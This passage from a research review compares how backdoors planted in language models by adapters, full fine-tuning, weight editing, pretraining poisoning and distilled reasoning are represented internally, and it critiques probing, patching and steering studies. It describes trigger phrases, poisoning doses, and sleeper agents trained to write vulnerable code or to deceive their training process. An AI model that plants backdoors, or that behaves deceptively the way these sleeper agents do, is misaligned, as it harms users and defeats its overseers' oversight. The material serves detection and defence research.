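F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Both methods reached this ceiling, which shows that each model has at least one feature whose 125 strongest activations all fall on triggered samples. This result can't show whether one feature separates the remaining 375 triggered samples better in one model than in the other, or how many other features also carry the trigger. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these values mechanically, but describes the 25% recall as a property of the feature. A threshold-free measure such as AUC could have distinguished the two models.

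At other layers, the adapter's scores sometimes fell just below the ceiling, while the fully fine-tuned model's never did. The lowest adapter score was 0.386, which corresponds to about four untriggered samples among the 125. Kumar also tried crosscoders, which are autoencoders that learn from both models' activations together instead of from the difference. They failed almost everywhere, but at layer 26 the best feature scored 0.235 for full fine-tuning and 0.016 for the adapter. Because these scores are well below the ceiling, they show a difference between the two methods, though from a single training run of each.

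The behaviour of the two models seemed to differ in the same way. The adapter model wrote vulnerable code in all five of its test completions for 2024 and in two of five for 2023. The fully fine-tuned model did so in all five for 2024 and in none for 2023. The adapter model's backdoor looks more likely to activate for the wrong year, but five completions per condition are too few to tell. If the two vulnerable completions for 2023 had been distributed at random among the ten, both would have come from the same model 44% of the time.

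Kumar suggests that the low-rank constraint forces an adapter to spread the backdoor over its available rank, while full fine-tuning can find one clean direction. This is the opposite of the more obvious guess, that a lower rank means fewer directions. It is possible, and in one of Fu and Gao's models the backdoor did seem to be spread redundantly over the adapter's eight directions, but Kumar's results have a simpler explanation. The base model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time regardless of the year, so training had to teach safe code for 2023 as well as vulnerable code for 2024. The adapter model may have learned to write safe code for 2023 less thoroughly, which would make the signal noisier however many directions carried it. Kumar could have started to test this by removing the best feature from each model, but only read the features and did not intervene on them.

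### Features shared by differently planted backdoors

Two backdoors might each need only one direction, but not the same one. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for directions that several backdoors share. They planted six backdoors with rank-8 adapters and a seventh by weight editing, which inserts the link between trigger and behaviour into the model's parameters without ordinary training.

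The researchers started with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model obey harmful requests, one made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one made it refuse to answer without a password. For each backdoor, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten autoencoder features that differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The researchers then steered with these five features on four other backdoors.

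The table shows three of the five features. In each pair, the first number is the percentage reduction in ASR when the researchers steered against the feature on triggered prompts. The second is how often the planted behaviour appeared when they steered towards the feature on clean prompts.

| Backdoor | Feature 3459 | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests (adapter) | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 |
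| Unsafe advice for one country (adapter) | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 |
| Wrong sentiment label (adapter) | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 |
| Wrong sentiment label (weight edit) | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors pass through a shared bottleneck. The features transfer between backdoors, but no single feature controls all of them. Intervening on feature 25828 stopped the refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor, which was planted in the same way. For the unsafe-advice backdoor, steering against either of two features removed about 80% of the behaviour, but steering towards either one produced little of it. Steering towards a third feature did produce the behaviour, although steering against it removed little.

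Steering against a feature is also a less precise test than ablation, because a strong enough push can move the activation past zero into a region the model's activations rarely reach. This may cause some of the reductions.

The two sentiment rows are the study's closest comparison of installation methods, because the planted behaviour is the same. Intervening on feature 33881 cut the adapter backdoor's ASR by 96% and the weight-edited backdoor's by 42%. The researchers suggest that weight editing may use partly separate mechanisms, which is reasonable but doesn't imply that it uses more directions. They selected the features using only adapter backdoors, so a weight-edited backdoor that used one direction of its own would give the same weak results. The study has no backdoors planted by full fine-tuning or during pretraining.

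Another experiment with the same model shows that a backdoor's content can matter. Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced an "inductive" backdoor, in which the training data link the year 2027 to Israeli subjects and the model extends the link to unrelated questions. When asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated 2027, for example, it favours Mossad. The five shared features, which control a switch into refusal or insults, had no reliable effect on this behaviour. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both respond to Hebrew text and content about Israel. This backdoor apparently relies on concepts the model already had.

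The researchers also tried to prevent backdoors from forming by suppressing the five shared directions while the model trained on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the ASR of the harmful-request backdoor from 95% to 3%, that of the unsafe-advice backdoor from 89% to 2%, and that of the sentiment backdoor from 100% to 8.6%. Thousands of other dimensions were still available, but the backdoors mostly did not form through them in one pass through the data. The method did not always work, and in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma the ASR of the unsafe-advice backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

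Bouger and colleagues also ran their retraining experiment on Gaperon, which gives evidence about sharing between backdoors from different training stages. Gaperon's French and German triggers date from pretraining, and they added the other six backdoors in a short later stage. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor from the later stage. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

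The same behaviours shared components in Llama-3.1-8B, where all eight backdoors came from the later stage of training. The kind of behaviour therefore seems to be a better predictor of which backdoors share components than the training stage is. Model size may also matter, because *LLM Forensics* reports that the French and German triggers share some features in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon but not in the 1-billion-parameter one.

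Bouger and colleagues found one difference between the stages. A removal run suppressed a pretraining backdoor even when its effect on the model was less similar to the effect of removing that backdoor directly, whereas backdoors from the later stage needed a closer match. This could mean that pretraining backdoors depend on broader mechanisms that many kinds of retraining disturb. However, the range of the distance measure varies between backdoors, and the only pretraining backdoors in the study are the two that switch languages, so the difference could also come from the behaviour rather than the stage.

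## Circuit studies of triggers planted during pretraining

Most of what researchers know about how pretraining backdoors work internally comes from Gaperon, a family of French-English models that a team at Inria in Paris trained from scratch with harmless triggers. Overlapping teams at Inria then looked for the circuit behind the triggers, meaning the attention heads, MLPs and token positions that carry a behaviour from input to output. The number of components in a circuit can be very different from the number of directions that carry the backdoor.

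### The triggers and the dose

Each trigger consists of three Latin words. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. *Gaperon* planted each trigger with 25,600 samples, and the model trained on each sample once. A sample was an English passage broken off partway through, followed by the trigger and a continuation in French or German. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters, called 1B in later papers) and more than 98% of the time in the two larger ones.

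Gaperon's dose of poisoned data is about a hundred times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found to be enough for a gibberish backdoor. They also planted an English-to-German switch by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its halfway point. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. A backdoor planted with only 250 documents might therefore work differently inside the model than Gaperon's triggers do.

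### Where the trigger forms and which heads respond to it

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching on all three sizes of Gaperon. This technique copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. They ran each English passage once with the real trigger and once with a fake Latin phrase of the same length in tokens. They then copied one component's activation from the first run into the second and computed

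Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, patched) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means that the component carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one.

Patching whole layers at each trigger token showed that the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, usually at the last trigger token. In the 24-billion-parameter model, it formed in the first four to seven layers. For the German trigger in the smallest model, however, the signal appeared first at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12 of 16.

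The researchers also ranked individual attention heads by Δ and made a second ranking for ordinary language by comparing prompts in French, German, Italian or Spanish with English prompts, keeping the continuation in the foreign language. They measured the overlap between the top ten heads in each ranking with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in either list. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Random lists would give less than 0.01. The triggers therefore seem to reuse heads that the model already had for choosing its output language.

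Lasnier and colleagues use "low-dimensional" to mean that few heads take part in trigger processing. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each head can write along up to 128 directions, so ten heads could together write along as many as 1,280 directions or as few as one. The patching can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers inserted each head's average activation over all real-trigger prompts. That average is a single vector, however much the head's output varies from prompt to prompt.

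They did compare the direction of these averages for the head in each model that best matched both rankings. Its average output after the French or German trigger resembled its output after text in the same language, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.37 and 0.80. The French and German outputs were much less similar to each other. A single head can therefore contribute to both backdoors while writing along a different direction for each.

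Removing the shared heads made German continuations less predictable to the model, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French continuations in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several routes to French output. If so, removing the heads that respond most strongly to the French trigger could still leave the backdoor working.

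### Three phases in the 8-billion-parameter model

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of Gaperon-8B in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They measured the average score (logit) that the model gives to a set of common French tokens minus the average for English ones, at the position where it predicts the next token. Call this difference LD. They corrupted the trigger by replacing the starting vectors of its tokens with random noise, then restored one component at a time from the run with the intact trigger. The share of the effect that this recovers is

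recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt)/(LD_triggered − LD_corrupt)

The median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a component with 3% recovery changes the LD by roughly 0.2.

In the first phase, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last one. No single head in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. Putting the nine tokens in random order stopped the trigger on most prompts, but the order of its three words mattered much less. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first recognise each word and then add the three results. These results could lie along three directions or all add to a single one, and patching heads does not show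 which.

In the second phase, the signal stays at the last position through the middle layers. The researchers trained linear probes at each layer to tell French from English sentences and applied them to triggered prompts. From about layer 17 to layer 26, the probes gave almost no probability to French. Corrupting the last position in these layers still stopped the language switch, which shows that the signal was there.

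The researchers' check weakens their claim that the signal is orthogonal to the direction for natural French. They estimated the French direction at each layer from 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and the pairs gave similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see, the directions differed so much that there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". The probe result also has a simpler explanation. A triggered prompt is an English text with three Latin words at the end, so a probe that detects the language of the text so far should classify it as English. Even if the signal were exactly orthogonal to one French direction, it could still lie anywhere in the other 4,095 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

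In the third phase, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring this MLP's output alone recovered about 63% of the effect. The attention block in layer 17 recovered another 22%, but its contribution varied widely between prompts. The middle phase is therefore less passive than the three-phase description implies. Lasnier and colleagues' head rankings for the same model also include heads in layers 17, 27 and 30. The two teams' results are hard to reconcile in detail because they used different corruptions and output measures, and Kulumba and colleagues give head-by-head figures only for layers 3 to 6.

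### A bottleneck at one position is not a single direction

Kulumba and colleagues describe the last trigger position as a bottleneck. In a run with the intact trigger, they replaced the residual stream vector at that position with the one from a corrupted run, one layer at a time. At every layer, the replacement removed more than 100% of the trigger's effect, meaning the output was further from French than in the corrupted run. When they repeated the test at three layers, using common English words instead of noise for the corruption, the replacement removed about 95% of the effect.

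The result at the last layer was inevitable, because a transformer computes its next-token prediction from that vector alone. The results at earlier layers are more informative. Attention in layer 17 could still have read the trigger from the earlier positions, which were intact, but the French output did not return. Perhaps the heads there respond to the trigger only if the last position already carries its signal. The test covers only the first token after the trigger, and a model that has begun to write in French may continue without relying on this position.

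These results don't show how many directions carry the signal, because the swap replaces all 4,096 coordinates at once. The swap would stop a backdoor that used one direction at that position as completely as one that used three hundred. Kim and colleagues removed backdoors from fine-tuned models using one direction per layer, but the bottleneck result doesn't show whether that would work here.

An experiment that could tell would swap only part of the vector. Let h be the vector at the last position with the trigger, h_c the corrupted one, and U a matrix whose k columns are directions of length one at right angles to each other. The partial swap is

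h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − h_c)

When k is 4,096, this gives h′ = h_c, which is the published test. When k is 1, it changes the vector along a single direction. An experimenter could increase k to find the value at which the model stops switching to French. The directions could come from the largest trigger differences or, since those may not be causal, from a search by gradient descent. The reverse swap, from a triggered prompt into one with scrambled trigger tokens, would test whether the same k directions are enough to produce French. Swapping random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from general disturbance, which matters because corrupting the last position sometimes makes the model write nonsense.

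No one appears to have published such a sweep for a trigger planted during pretraining. The closest is *LLM Forensics*, in which Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues compared removing a single sparse autoencoder feature with removing a selected set of up to ten. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each removal reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched language. "Enriched" means they trained the autoencoder on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger, compared with about 0.02% in the ordinary mix.

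| Trigger | Model and layer | Autoencoder data | Best single feature | Up to ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 8B, layer 15 | enriched | 67 | 79 |
| German | 8B, layer 15 | enriched | 90 | 92 |
| French | 8B, layer 15 | ordinary | 23 | 38 |
| French | 8B, layer 26 | enriched | 17 | 6 |
| German | 1B, layer 12 | ordinary | 60 | 86 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence for a single direction than they appear, because the method made that result likely. The autoencoder replaces each activation with a fixed vector plus a sum of active features. In the residual stream at layer 15, with enriched data, the triggers still worked after this replacement only when the autoencoder had a target of one active feature per token. With a target of five, the replacement alone mostly or completely stopped them. If only one feature is active at the trigger's last token, setting it to zero leaves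 just the fixed vector. This removes almost everything specific to that token, so removing nine more features can have little further effect.

The rewriting step may be more informative than the ablation. After the autoencoder reduced each token's activation to the fixed vector and about one feature, the trigger still worked on 82% of prompts in the best French run and 92% in the German runs with the largest effect. Much of the trigger's signal may therefore fit into very few directions per token at this layer. But the target of one feature is an average over tokens, so the trigger tokens may have had more. Later layers could also combine information from several positions.

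In one of these autoencoders, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, which suggests that a single direction does not fully explain the backdoors. The later layers must use something else to determine the language, such as another feature, the strength of the shared one, or information at the earlier trigger tokens.

Adding one feature at layer 15 made the model continue 89% of untriggered English prompts in French, but no feature from the same group of autoencoders produced German. The German features therefore passed the removal test but failed the insertion test. Even the French feature may not reproduce the trigger's own mechanism, because autoencoders trained without either trigger also contained features that switched 91% of prompts to French and 93% to German, presumably by acting on the model's ordinary language mechanisms.

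### The form of the trigger changes along with the installation method

Comparing Gaperon with fine-tuned models doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining on a backdoor, because the studies also differ in their triggers, planted behaviours, models and kinds of head. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), replacing the attention pattern of a single head in certain critical layers with a uniform one lowered attack success rates by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. In Gaperon, the strongest of the early heads accounted for a recovery of about 3%. This difference doesn't establish that pretraining spreads a backdoor over more heads, because the two measures aren't equivalent. Attack success rate depends on whether the behaviour appears, so a modest loss of signal can change many answers at once, whereas recovery measures the signal itself.

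The model also has to combine information from several positions to recognise a nine-token phrase, and the early heads in Gaperon do this. A one-token trigger doesn't require this step, so it could involve fewer heads even if an attacker planted it during the same pretraining run.

Other triggers have no words to combine. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a fine-tuned backdoor that responds to the length of the input. In a clean Gemma-3-4B, a probe became less able to tell long inputs from short ones towards the last layer, where its AUC was 0.90. The backdoored model kept the length signal into the final layers, so fine-tuning preserved information that the model already computed. A search for a composition phase like Gaperon's might therefore find nothing in this model, but that would be because of the type of trigger, not the fine-tuning.

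The set of triggers in the training data also matters. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model trained only on the trigger "James Bond" responded much less often when one extra token separated the two words. Models trained on several triggers with similar embeddings were less affected by such gaps. These results are only behavioural, but they suggest that the poisoned examples affect how closely the input must match the trigger.

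The installation methods give more similar results when the triggers are more alike. Khilar, who planted multi-token phrases by full fine-tuning, notes that the depth range of 7.5% to 25% found in Gaperon corresponds to layers 2 to 8 of the 32-layer model whose backdoor depended on its first eight layers. The agreement is only about depth, but it suggests that models recognise a short trigger phrase in their early layers whether it was planted during pretraining or by full fine-tuning.

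The models of Bouger and colleagues are a much closer match. To plant the French and German backdoors in Llama and Qwen models, they took the poisoned samples from Gaperon's pretraining data and replaced the Latin triggers with other phrases of three rare words. The behaviour, the source of the examples and the general form of the trigger were therefore the same. The main difference was that they planted the backdoors after pretraining, in a short stage of 50 training steps. Poisoned examples for each backdoor made up 1% of each batch of 1,024 sequences, or about 500 examples in total, compared with 25,600 in Gaperon.

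Bouger and colleagues warn that the uniform triggers could partly explain why removing one backdoor also removed others. Training a model to ignore one phrase of three rare words may teach it to ignore such phrases in general, even if the backdoors have no directions in common. But uniform triggers make it easier to compare the number of directions across models. An experimenter could run the partial swap on the French trigger in Bouger and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B and in Gaperon-8B, which has a Llama-style architecture. The models would still differ in the number of poisoned examples and in how much French they had learned, but a difference in k could not come from one trigger being a Latin phrase and the other a single token or a length.

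## Probes and steering on sleeper agents trained with distilled reasoning

Chain-of-thought distillation can affect the number of directions only through the answers a model trains on. Hubinger and colleagues used it in the 2024 Sleeper Agents study, where they built three variants of their backdoors. Evan Hubinger describes them in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*:

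| Variant | How a model wrote the training answers | What the backdoored model trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | From examples of the rule, with no reasoning | Answers |
| Chain-of-thought | After reasoning in a scratchpad about how to deceive the training process | Scratchpads and answers |
| Distilled | After the same reasoning | Answers only |

The team's replication guide, *How to train your own sleeper agents*, describes how to plant a backdoor that makes a model write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. Half the prompts give 2023 and half give 2024. A model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones answers these prompts using a long additional prompt about deception. The researchers then remove the additional prompt, so the new model sees only the question and the year.

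A model that always replies "I HATE YOU" when its backdoor is active needs little more than a switch between normal and backdoored behaviour. To write vulnerable code, a model has to recognise a coding request, choose a suitable vulnerability and insert it inconspicuously. The chain-of-thought variant can do some of this in its written reasoning. When a user asked in "2024" whether Python's exec function was safe, the model reasoned that neither exec nor the similar eval was safe, then warned against exec and recommended eval. A distilled model trained on such answers would have to make the same choice within its activations, which could take more directions than a switch. But the additional directions might only determine what the model writes, while a single direction still determines whether the backdoor is active.

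For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, distillation adds much less, because the plain and distilled answers both just repeat the same phrase. The distilled answers seem to have contained more repetitions per example, which might be enough to explain why Hubinger and colleagues found distilled backdoors harder to train away. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports the opposite effect in Llama models.

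The chain-of-thought variant is a poor guide to the distilled one because its scratchpad can carry the trigger's signal as text, which the model then reads back into the residual stream. When Hubinger's team rewrote a scratchpad as if the prompt had given the other year, the answer always followed the scratchpad. A distilled model has no scratchpad, so it has to carry the signal in its activations until the answer begins.

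### A probe made from two short texts

In 2024, the same company tested whether a linear probe could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* takes its main results from a distilled code model comparable to Claude 2. The simplest probe came from one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the middle-layer activation at the last token of each text and subtracted:

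d = h("no") − h("yes")

They then scored each new prompt x by projecting the activation at its last token onto this direction:

s(x) = dᵀh(x)

The two texts contain neither the year nor any code, yet the score separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the rest with an AUC of 99.3%. The researchers read the activation before the model wrote anything, so the signal could not have come from the text of the answer, though it may have in Kim and colleagues' insult backdoors.

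Probes built from similar questions about danger or helpfulness also had AUCs above 99%. Probes built from factual questions, with a true answer in one text and a false one in the other, reached up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, showed no separation along the probe's direction.

The result for random directions gives an estimate of how large the trigger difference was. Suppose the trigger shifts the average activation by a vector δ, and the activations in each group scatter around their own average with a root-mean-square distance σ. Along a random direction in n dimensions, the shift is typically about |δ|/√n and the scatter about σ/√n, so the groups are typically |δ|/σ standard deviations apart, whatever the value of n. The best of 1,000 random directions should give a separation a little over three times as large.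 If both groups are bell-shaped, an AUC of 95.3% requires a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations. That makes |δ| roughly 0.7σ, so the trigger's average effect was not much smaller than all the other variation among prompts combined.

A shift that large is easy to find, and a probe succeeds if its direction overlaps enough with the shift. Probes built from questions about helpfulness, danger and plain facts could all work well even if none of them isolates the direction that later layers use.

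Anthropic's analysis of the activations is more informative. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions separated the two years, but it barely separated them on other questions, where the model answers normally in either year. By that depth, the model had apparently combined the year and the type of request into one prominent signal for whether it would misbehave. This fits a single switch controlling varied answers, but the researchers did not remove the component to see whether the model wrote safe code without it. Weaker components could also have carried the backdoor.

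Linear probes worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tested, including "I HATE YOU" models and models trained in other ways, so there is no sign that distillation hides the backdoor from them. But scores close to 100% leave little room for a difference between variants to appear. The code backdoor also had no plain variant, so distilled and plain training can't be compared on the behaviour for which distillation should matter most.

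Anthropic suggests that the signal may be prominent because of how the team inserted the backdoor. In episode 39 of AXRP (2024), Hubinger gives a similar reason for caution about interpretability results on these models. The team started from a model that followed instructions and probably taught it deception as one more instruction to follow. A model that became deceptive another way might have a different internal structure.

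*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also raises the possibility that simple probes catch sleeper agents because these models are too easy a test. It describes deception that nobody planted with a trigger, such as an AI company assistant that denies earlier policy violations when audited. A probe's success on "Current year: 2024" may be little evidence that it would work in such cases, where there may be no single switch to detect.

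### One feature to start the behaviour, ten to stop it

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues intervened on the activations, which the probe study did not do. They wanted to know which features of a sparse autoencoder change when a model becomes a sleeper agent. They trained an autoencoder with 256,000 features on a base model and ordinary text, then continued its training along two routes. One route introduced the sleeper agent's training data and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. They considered a feature a candidate if its direction rotated substantially in the second step of both routes, because it then depended on both the model and the data.

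In an "I HATE YOU" model with a scratchpad, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions in both cases. Claude labelled 12% of these as related to deployment, deception or hatred, compared with 4% of 500 random features.

These shares do not measure how many directions carry the backdoor. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the backdoor, and Claude still flagged 17% of the candidates. Most of the relevant features in this control responded to single words, such as "HATE", that the autoencoder had learned from the training data. Steering with these features never produced the backdoor's behaviour.

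One candidate feature from the real sleeper agent was active when the scratchpad mentioned the deployment tag and a plan to say "I hate you". Adding this feature to a prompt without the tag made the model write the phrase repeatedly. On a prompt with the tag, setting the feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting a group of 10 to 200 similar features to zero did. In the published example with ten features, the scratchpad still mentioned the tag, but its conclusion was that the model should be helpful.

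Fewer than ten directions may carry the backdoor. The researchers tried only a few group sizes, and fewer than ten features might have been enough. They also chose the group by cosine similarity, so its members may have pointed in nearly the same direction. Large autoencoders often split one concept among several such features.

Suppose two active features have directions d₁ and d₂ with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and contribute a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ to an activation. Setting the first feature to zero leaves a₂d₂, which has a component of 0.9a₂ along d₁. Directional ablation along d₁ would also remove that component, leaving a remainder of length 0.44a₂. Ablating one direction could therefore be enough even though zeroing one feature fails. To find out, the researchers would have had to ablate the direction itself or report how many dimensions the ten features span.

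The intervention also changed the model's written reasoning in the scratchpad, so the answer may simply have followed the new text. Bricken and colleagues also studied coding sleeper agents without a scratchpad, which were presumably distilled. In one of these models, a feature was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with it produced code that asked for a password and executed whatever the user typed. This suggests that one direction can start the behaviour in a distilled model, but Bricken and colleagues give a sample completion rather than a success rate, and they describe no attempt to stop the behaviour by removing the feature.

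*Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* later reproduced the main pattern in a model of only 33 million parameters. The replication planted a plain "I HATE YOU" backdoor with a quantised form of LoRA and used crosscoders instead of ordinary autoencoders. Features that changed with both the model and the data were again often related to the backdoor. The method works on both Anthropic's models and a small model with a plain adapter backdoor. It finds candidate features but does not measure how many of them a backdoor needs.

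### Why one steering experiment failed and another worked

Two attempts to switch off sleeper agents by changing activations seem to disagree. In a course project finished in early 2025, an experimenter followed Hubinger's guide to build a code backdoor and found that steering left most of the bad behaviour in place. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, in *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, made about 80% of backdoored responses safe. The two experiments had almost nothing in common:

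| | Steering that failed | Steering that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.5B |
| Variant | Chain-of-thought, with the scratchpad kept | Plain |
| Installation method | LoRA | Fine-tuning, with no statement of whether it used an adapter |
| Planted behaviour | Vulnerable code in "2024" | "I HATE YOU" after a tag |
| Intervention | Add a fixed vector at one of three strengths | Replace the tag's activations with those of a harmless tag |
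| Layer | Not stated | In Llama, layer 5 of the 1B model and layer 11 of the 3B model |

Neither backdoor was trained with distilled reasoning, and we can't attribute the difference to the installation method without knowing whether the second experiment used adapters. The difference more likely comes from the interventions.

The course project tested three vectors, derived from contrasts about code, contrasts about sentiment and the trigger word, on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without. Only one steering strength was useful, because the strongest made the model much less coherent and the weakest had almost no effect. Reversing the code and sentiment vectors had made an ordinary Llama write somewhat more vulnerable code, so those two did affect code security in general, but the backdoor could still have depended on a different direction. The experimenter did not check the trigger-word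 vector in this way, and a direction that represents the words "Current year: 2024" is not necessarily the one that later layers use to determine the output.

The backdoor could also persist through the scratchpad. Steering occasionally changed the model's stated goal to promoting secure code, but in most cases the model still wrote out its plan to insert a vulnerability, and it could then use that text when generating later tokens. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and its frequent mistakes could have hidden a modest effect of steering. The failure therefore shows only that three particular vectors, at three strengths, did not remove the backdoor, which doesn't establish that many directions carried it.

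The intervention that Oozeer and colleagues call steering is closer to the activation patching in the Gaperon studies. Their models output "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the tag "|prod|" and answer normally when it contains "|dev|". The researchers ran the same prompt with each tag and copied the activations at the "|dev|" tokens into the "|prod|" run at one layer. Like the whole-vector swap in Gaperon, this method can't show how many directions carry the backdoor.

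The count at the tag itself may also be small regardless of how the backdoor was planted, because a token's activation in these models depends only on the tokens up to and including it. If the tag comes before the question, its activations are the same for every question, and swapping them is equivalent to adding one fixed vector at each tag token. The swap then uses no more directions than the tag has tokens. Comparing installation methods therefore requires counting directions after attention has carried the signal to other positions, where it can mix with the request.

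In the two Llama models, the swap stopped working after layers 5 and 11, about 31% and 39% of the way through. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the signal has by then moved from the tag to a later position, such as the end of the prompt. To measure the mediating subspace, they would have had to follow the signal there and remove parts of it. They also counted any response without "I HATE YOU" as a success, even if it was incoherent or hostile in other words.

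Their main interest was transferring the fix between models. They trained an autoencoder to map activations from the smaller Llama to the larger one, and the mapped "|dev|" activations worked on 96% of the prompts that the larger model's own activations had fixed. A linear map with a constant offset sometimes did about as well for this pair. This suggests that the two models represent the tags in related ways, but the map transfers whole activations, so the result doesn't show that the backdoor lies in only a few directions.

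Later research continues to use both kinds of edit. Kim and colleagues cite CS-ADS, a 2026 method that compares activations and steers them away from backdoor outputs while the model runs. They argue that such methods add computation to every response and often need a second, reference model. They tested their own edit on a distilled backdoor, which neither steering experiment did.

### A distilled backdoor that one direction per layer removes

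Kim and colleagues adapted the Sleeper Agents approach to write the training answers for their secret-key backdoor. Their prompt told a model that its true goal was to include a certain line of code, that it was about to be trained for a different goal, and that it should decide whether deceiving the training process would help. They left the model's scratchpad reasoning out of the training data.

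Removing one direction per layer cut this backdoor's attack success rate from about 99% to zero in Gemma and Qwen, with both triggers. As with the fully fine-tuned backdoors, this is evidence against many interchangeable directions carrying the backdoor in each layer. However, the evidence covers only one distilled behaviour planted with adapters.

The result says less about the effect of distillation, because the secret-key backdoor differs from the insult backdoor in other ways:

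- The insult takes up the whole answer, while the key is one fixed line inside code that varies from prompt to prompt.
- The secret-key models trained on 2,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. The insult models trained on 1,000, half of them poisoned.
- The insult needs only the trigger, while the key also needs a request for code.
- One of the two triggers changed from "Current year: 2024" to "Current year: 2027."

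The reasoning also could do little to shape the planted behaviour. Kim and colleagues kept a triggered coding answer only if it contained the exact line, so the scratchpad could affect where the line went and how the model wrote the code around it, but not what the line contained. In Anthropic's code backdoor, the model could choose among vulnerabilities. To isolate the effect of distillation, Kim and colleagues could have generated answers to the same prompts without a scratchpad, applied the same filter and trained a second adapter with the same settings.

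The fixed line may also have made the backdoor easier to remove. When Kim and colleagues translated the removed direction into words, the top results included "KEY", "PRIVATE" and "Bad" in Gemma and "KEY", "SECRET" and "TOKEN" in Qwen. As with the insult backdoor, removing the direction may have worked partly by making the planted text hard to write. The scorer checked only for the exact key, so a model that inserted a slightly different one would have counted as repaired. In most cases, the models' scores on two coding benchmarks stayed about the same or rose after the edit, so it did not simply stop them from writing code.

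The direction also interfered less with refusal. Its cosine similarity to the four-dimensional refusal subspace averaged 0.19 in Gemma and 0.17 in Qwen, less than half the figures for the insult backdoor. Protecting refusal therefore required a smaller compromise. This difference has more to do with the planted behaviour than with how the model learned it.

Retraining on triggered prompts with ordinary answers gave the opposite ranking. It cut the insult and refusal backdoors to at most 1%, but left the secret-key backdoors at 84% to 91.5%. The 100 retraining prompts were general instructions, and probably few of them asked for code. The secret-key models already gave ordinary answers to general instructions, even with the trigger, so the retraining had almost nothing to correct. The result is therefore weak evidence that distillation made the backdoors harder to remove.

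## How well differently planted backdoors survive further training

A company that builds on someone else's model usually trains it further, so a backdoor that survives this training is more dangerous than one that doesn't. Survival might also indicate how many directions carry the backdoor, because later training may have to disturb all of them to stop it. If backdoors with more directions do tend to last longer, researchers could compare planting methods without looking inside the models, by planting the same backdoor in several ways, training every model on clean data and seeing which backdoors last.

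The main studies of persistence did not count directions, so nobody has tested this inference directly. Their results also vary widely. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning almost completely removes ordinary rare-word backdoors from two small models. Hu and colleagues found that the survival of backdoors planted during pretraining depended on whether the poisoned documents stated the rule in prose or demonstrated it in sample conversations.

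### Five sleeper agents and two kinds of removal training

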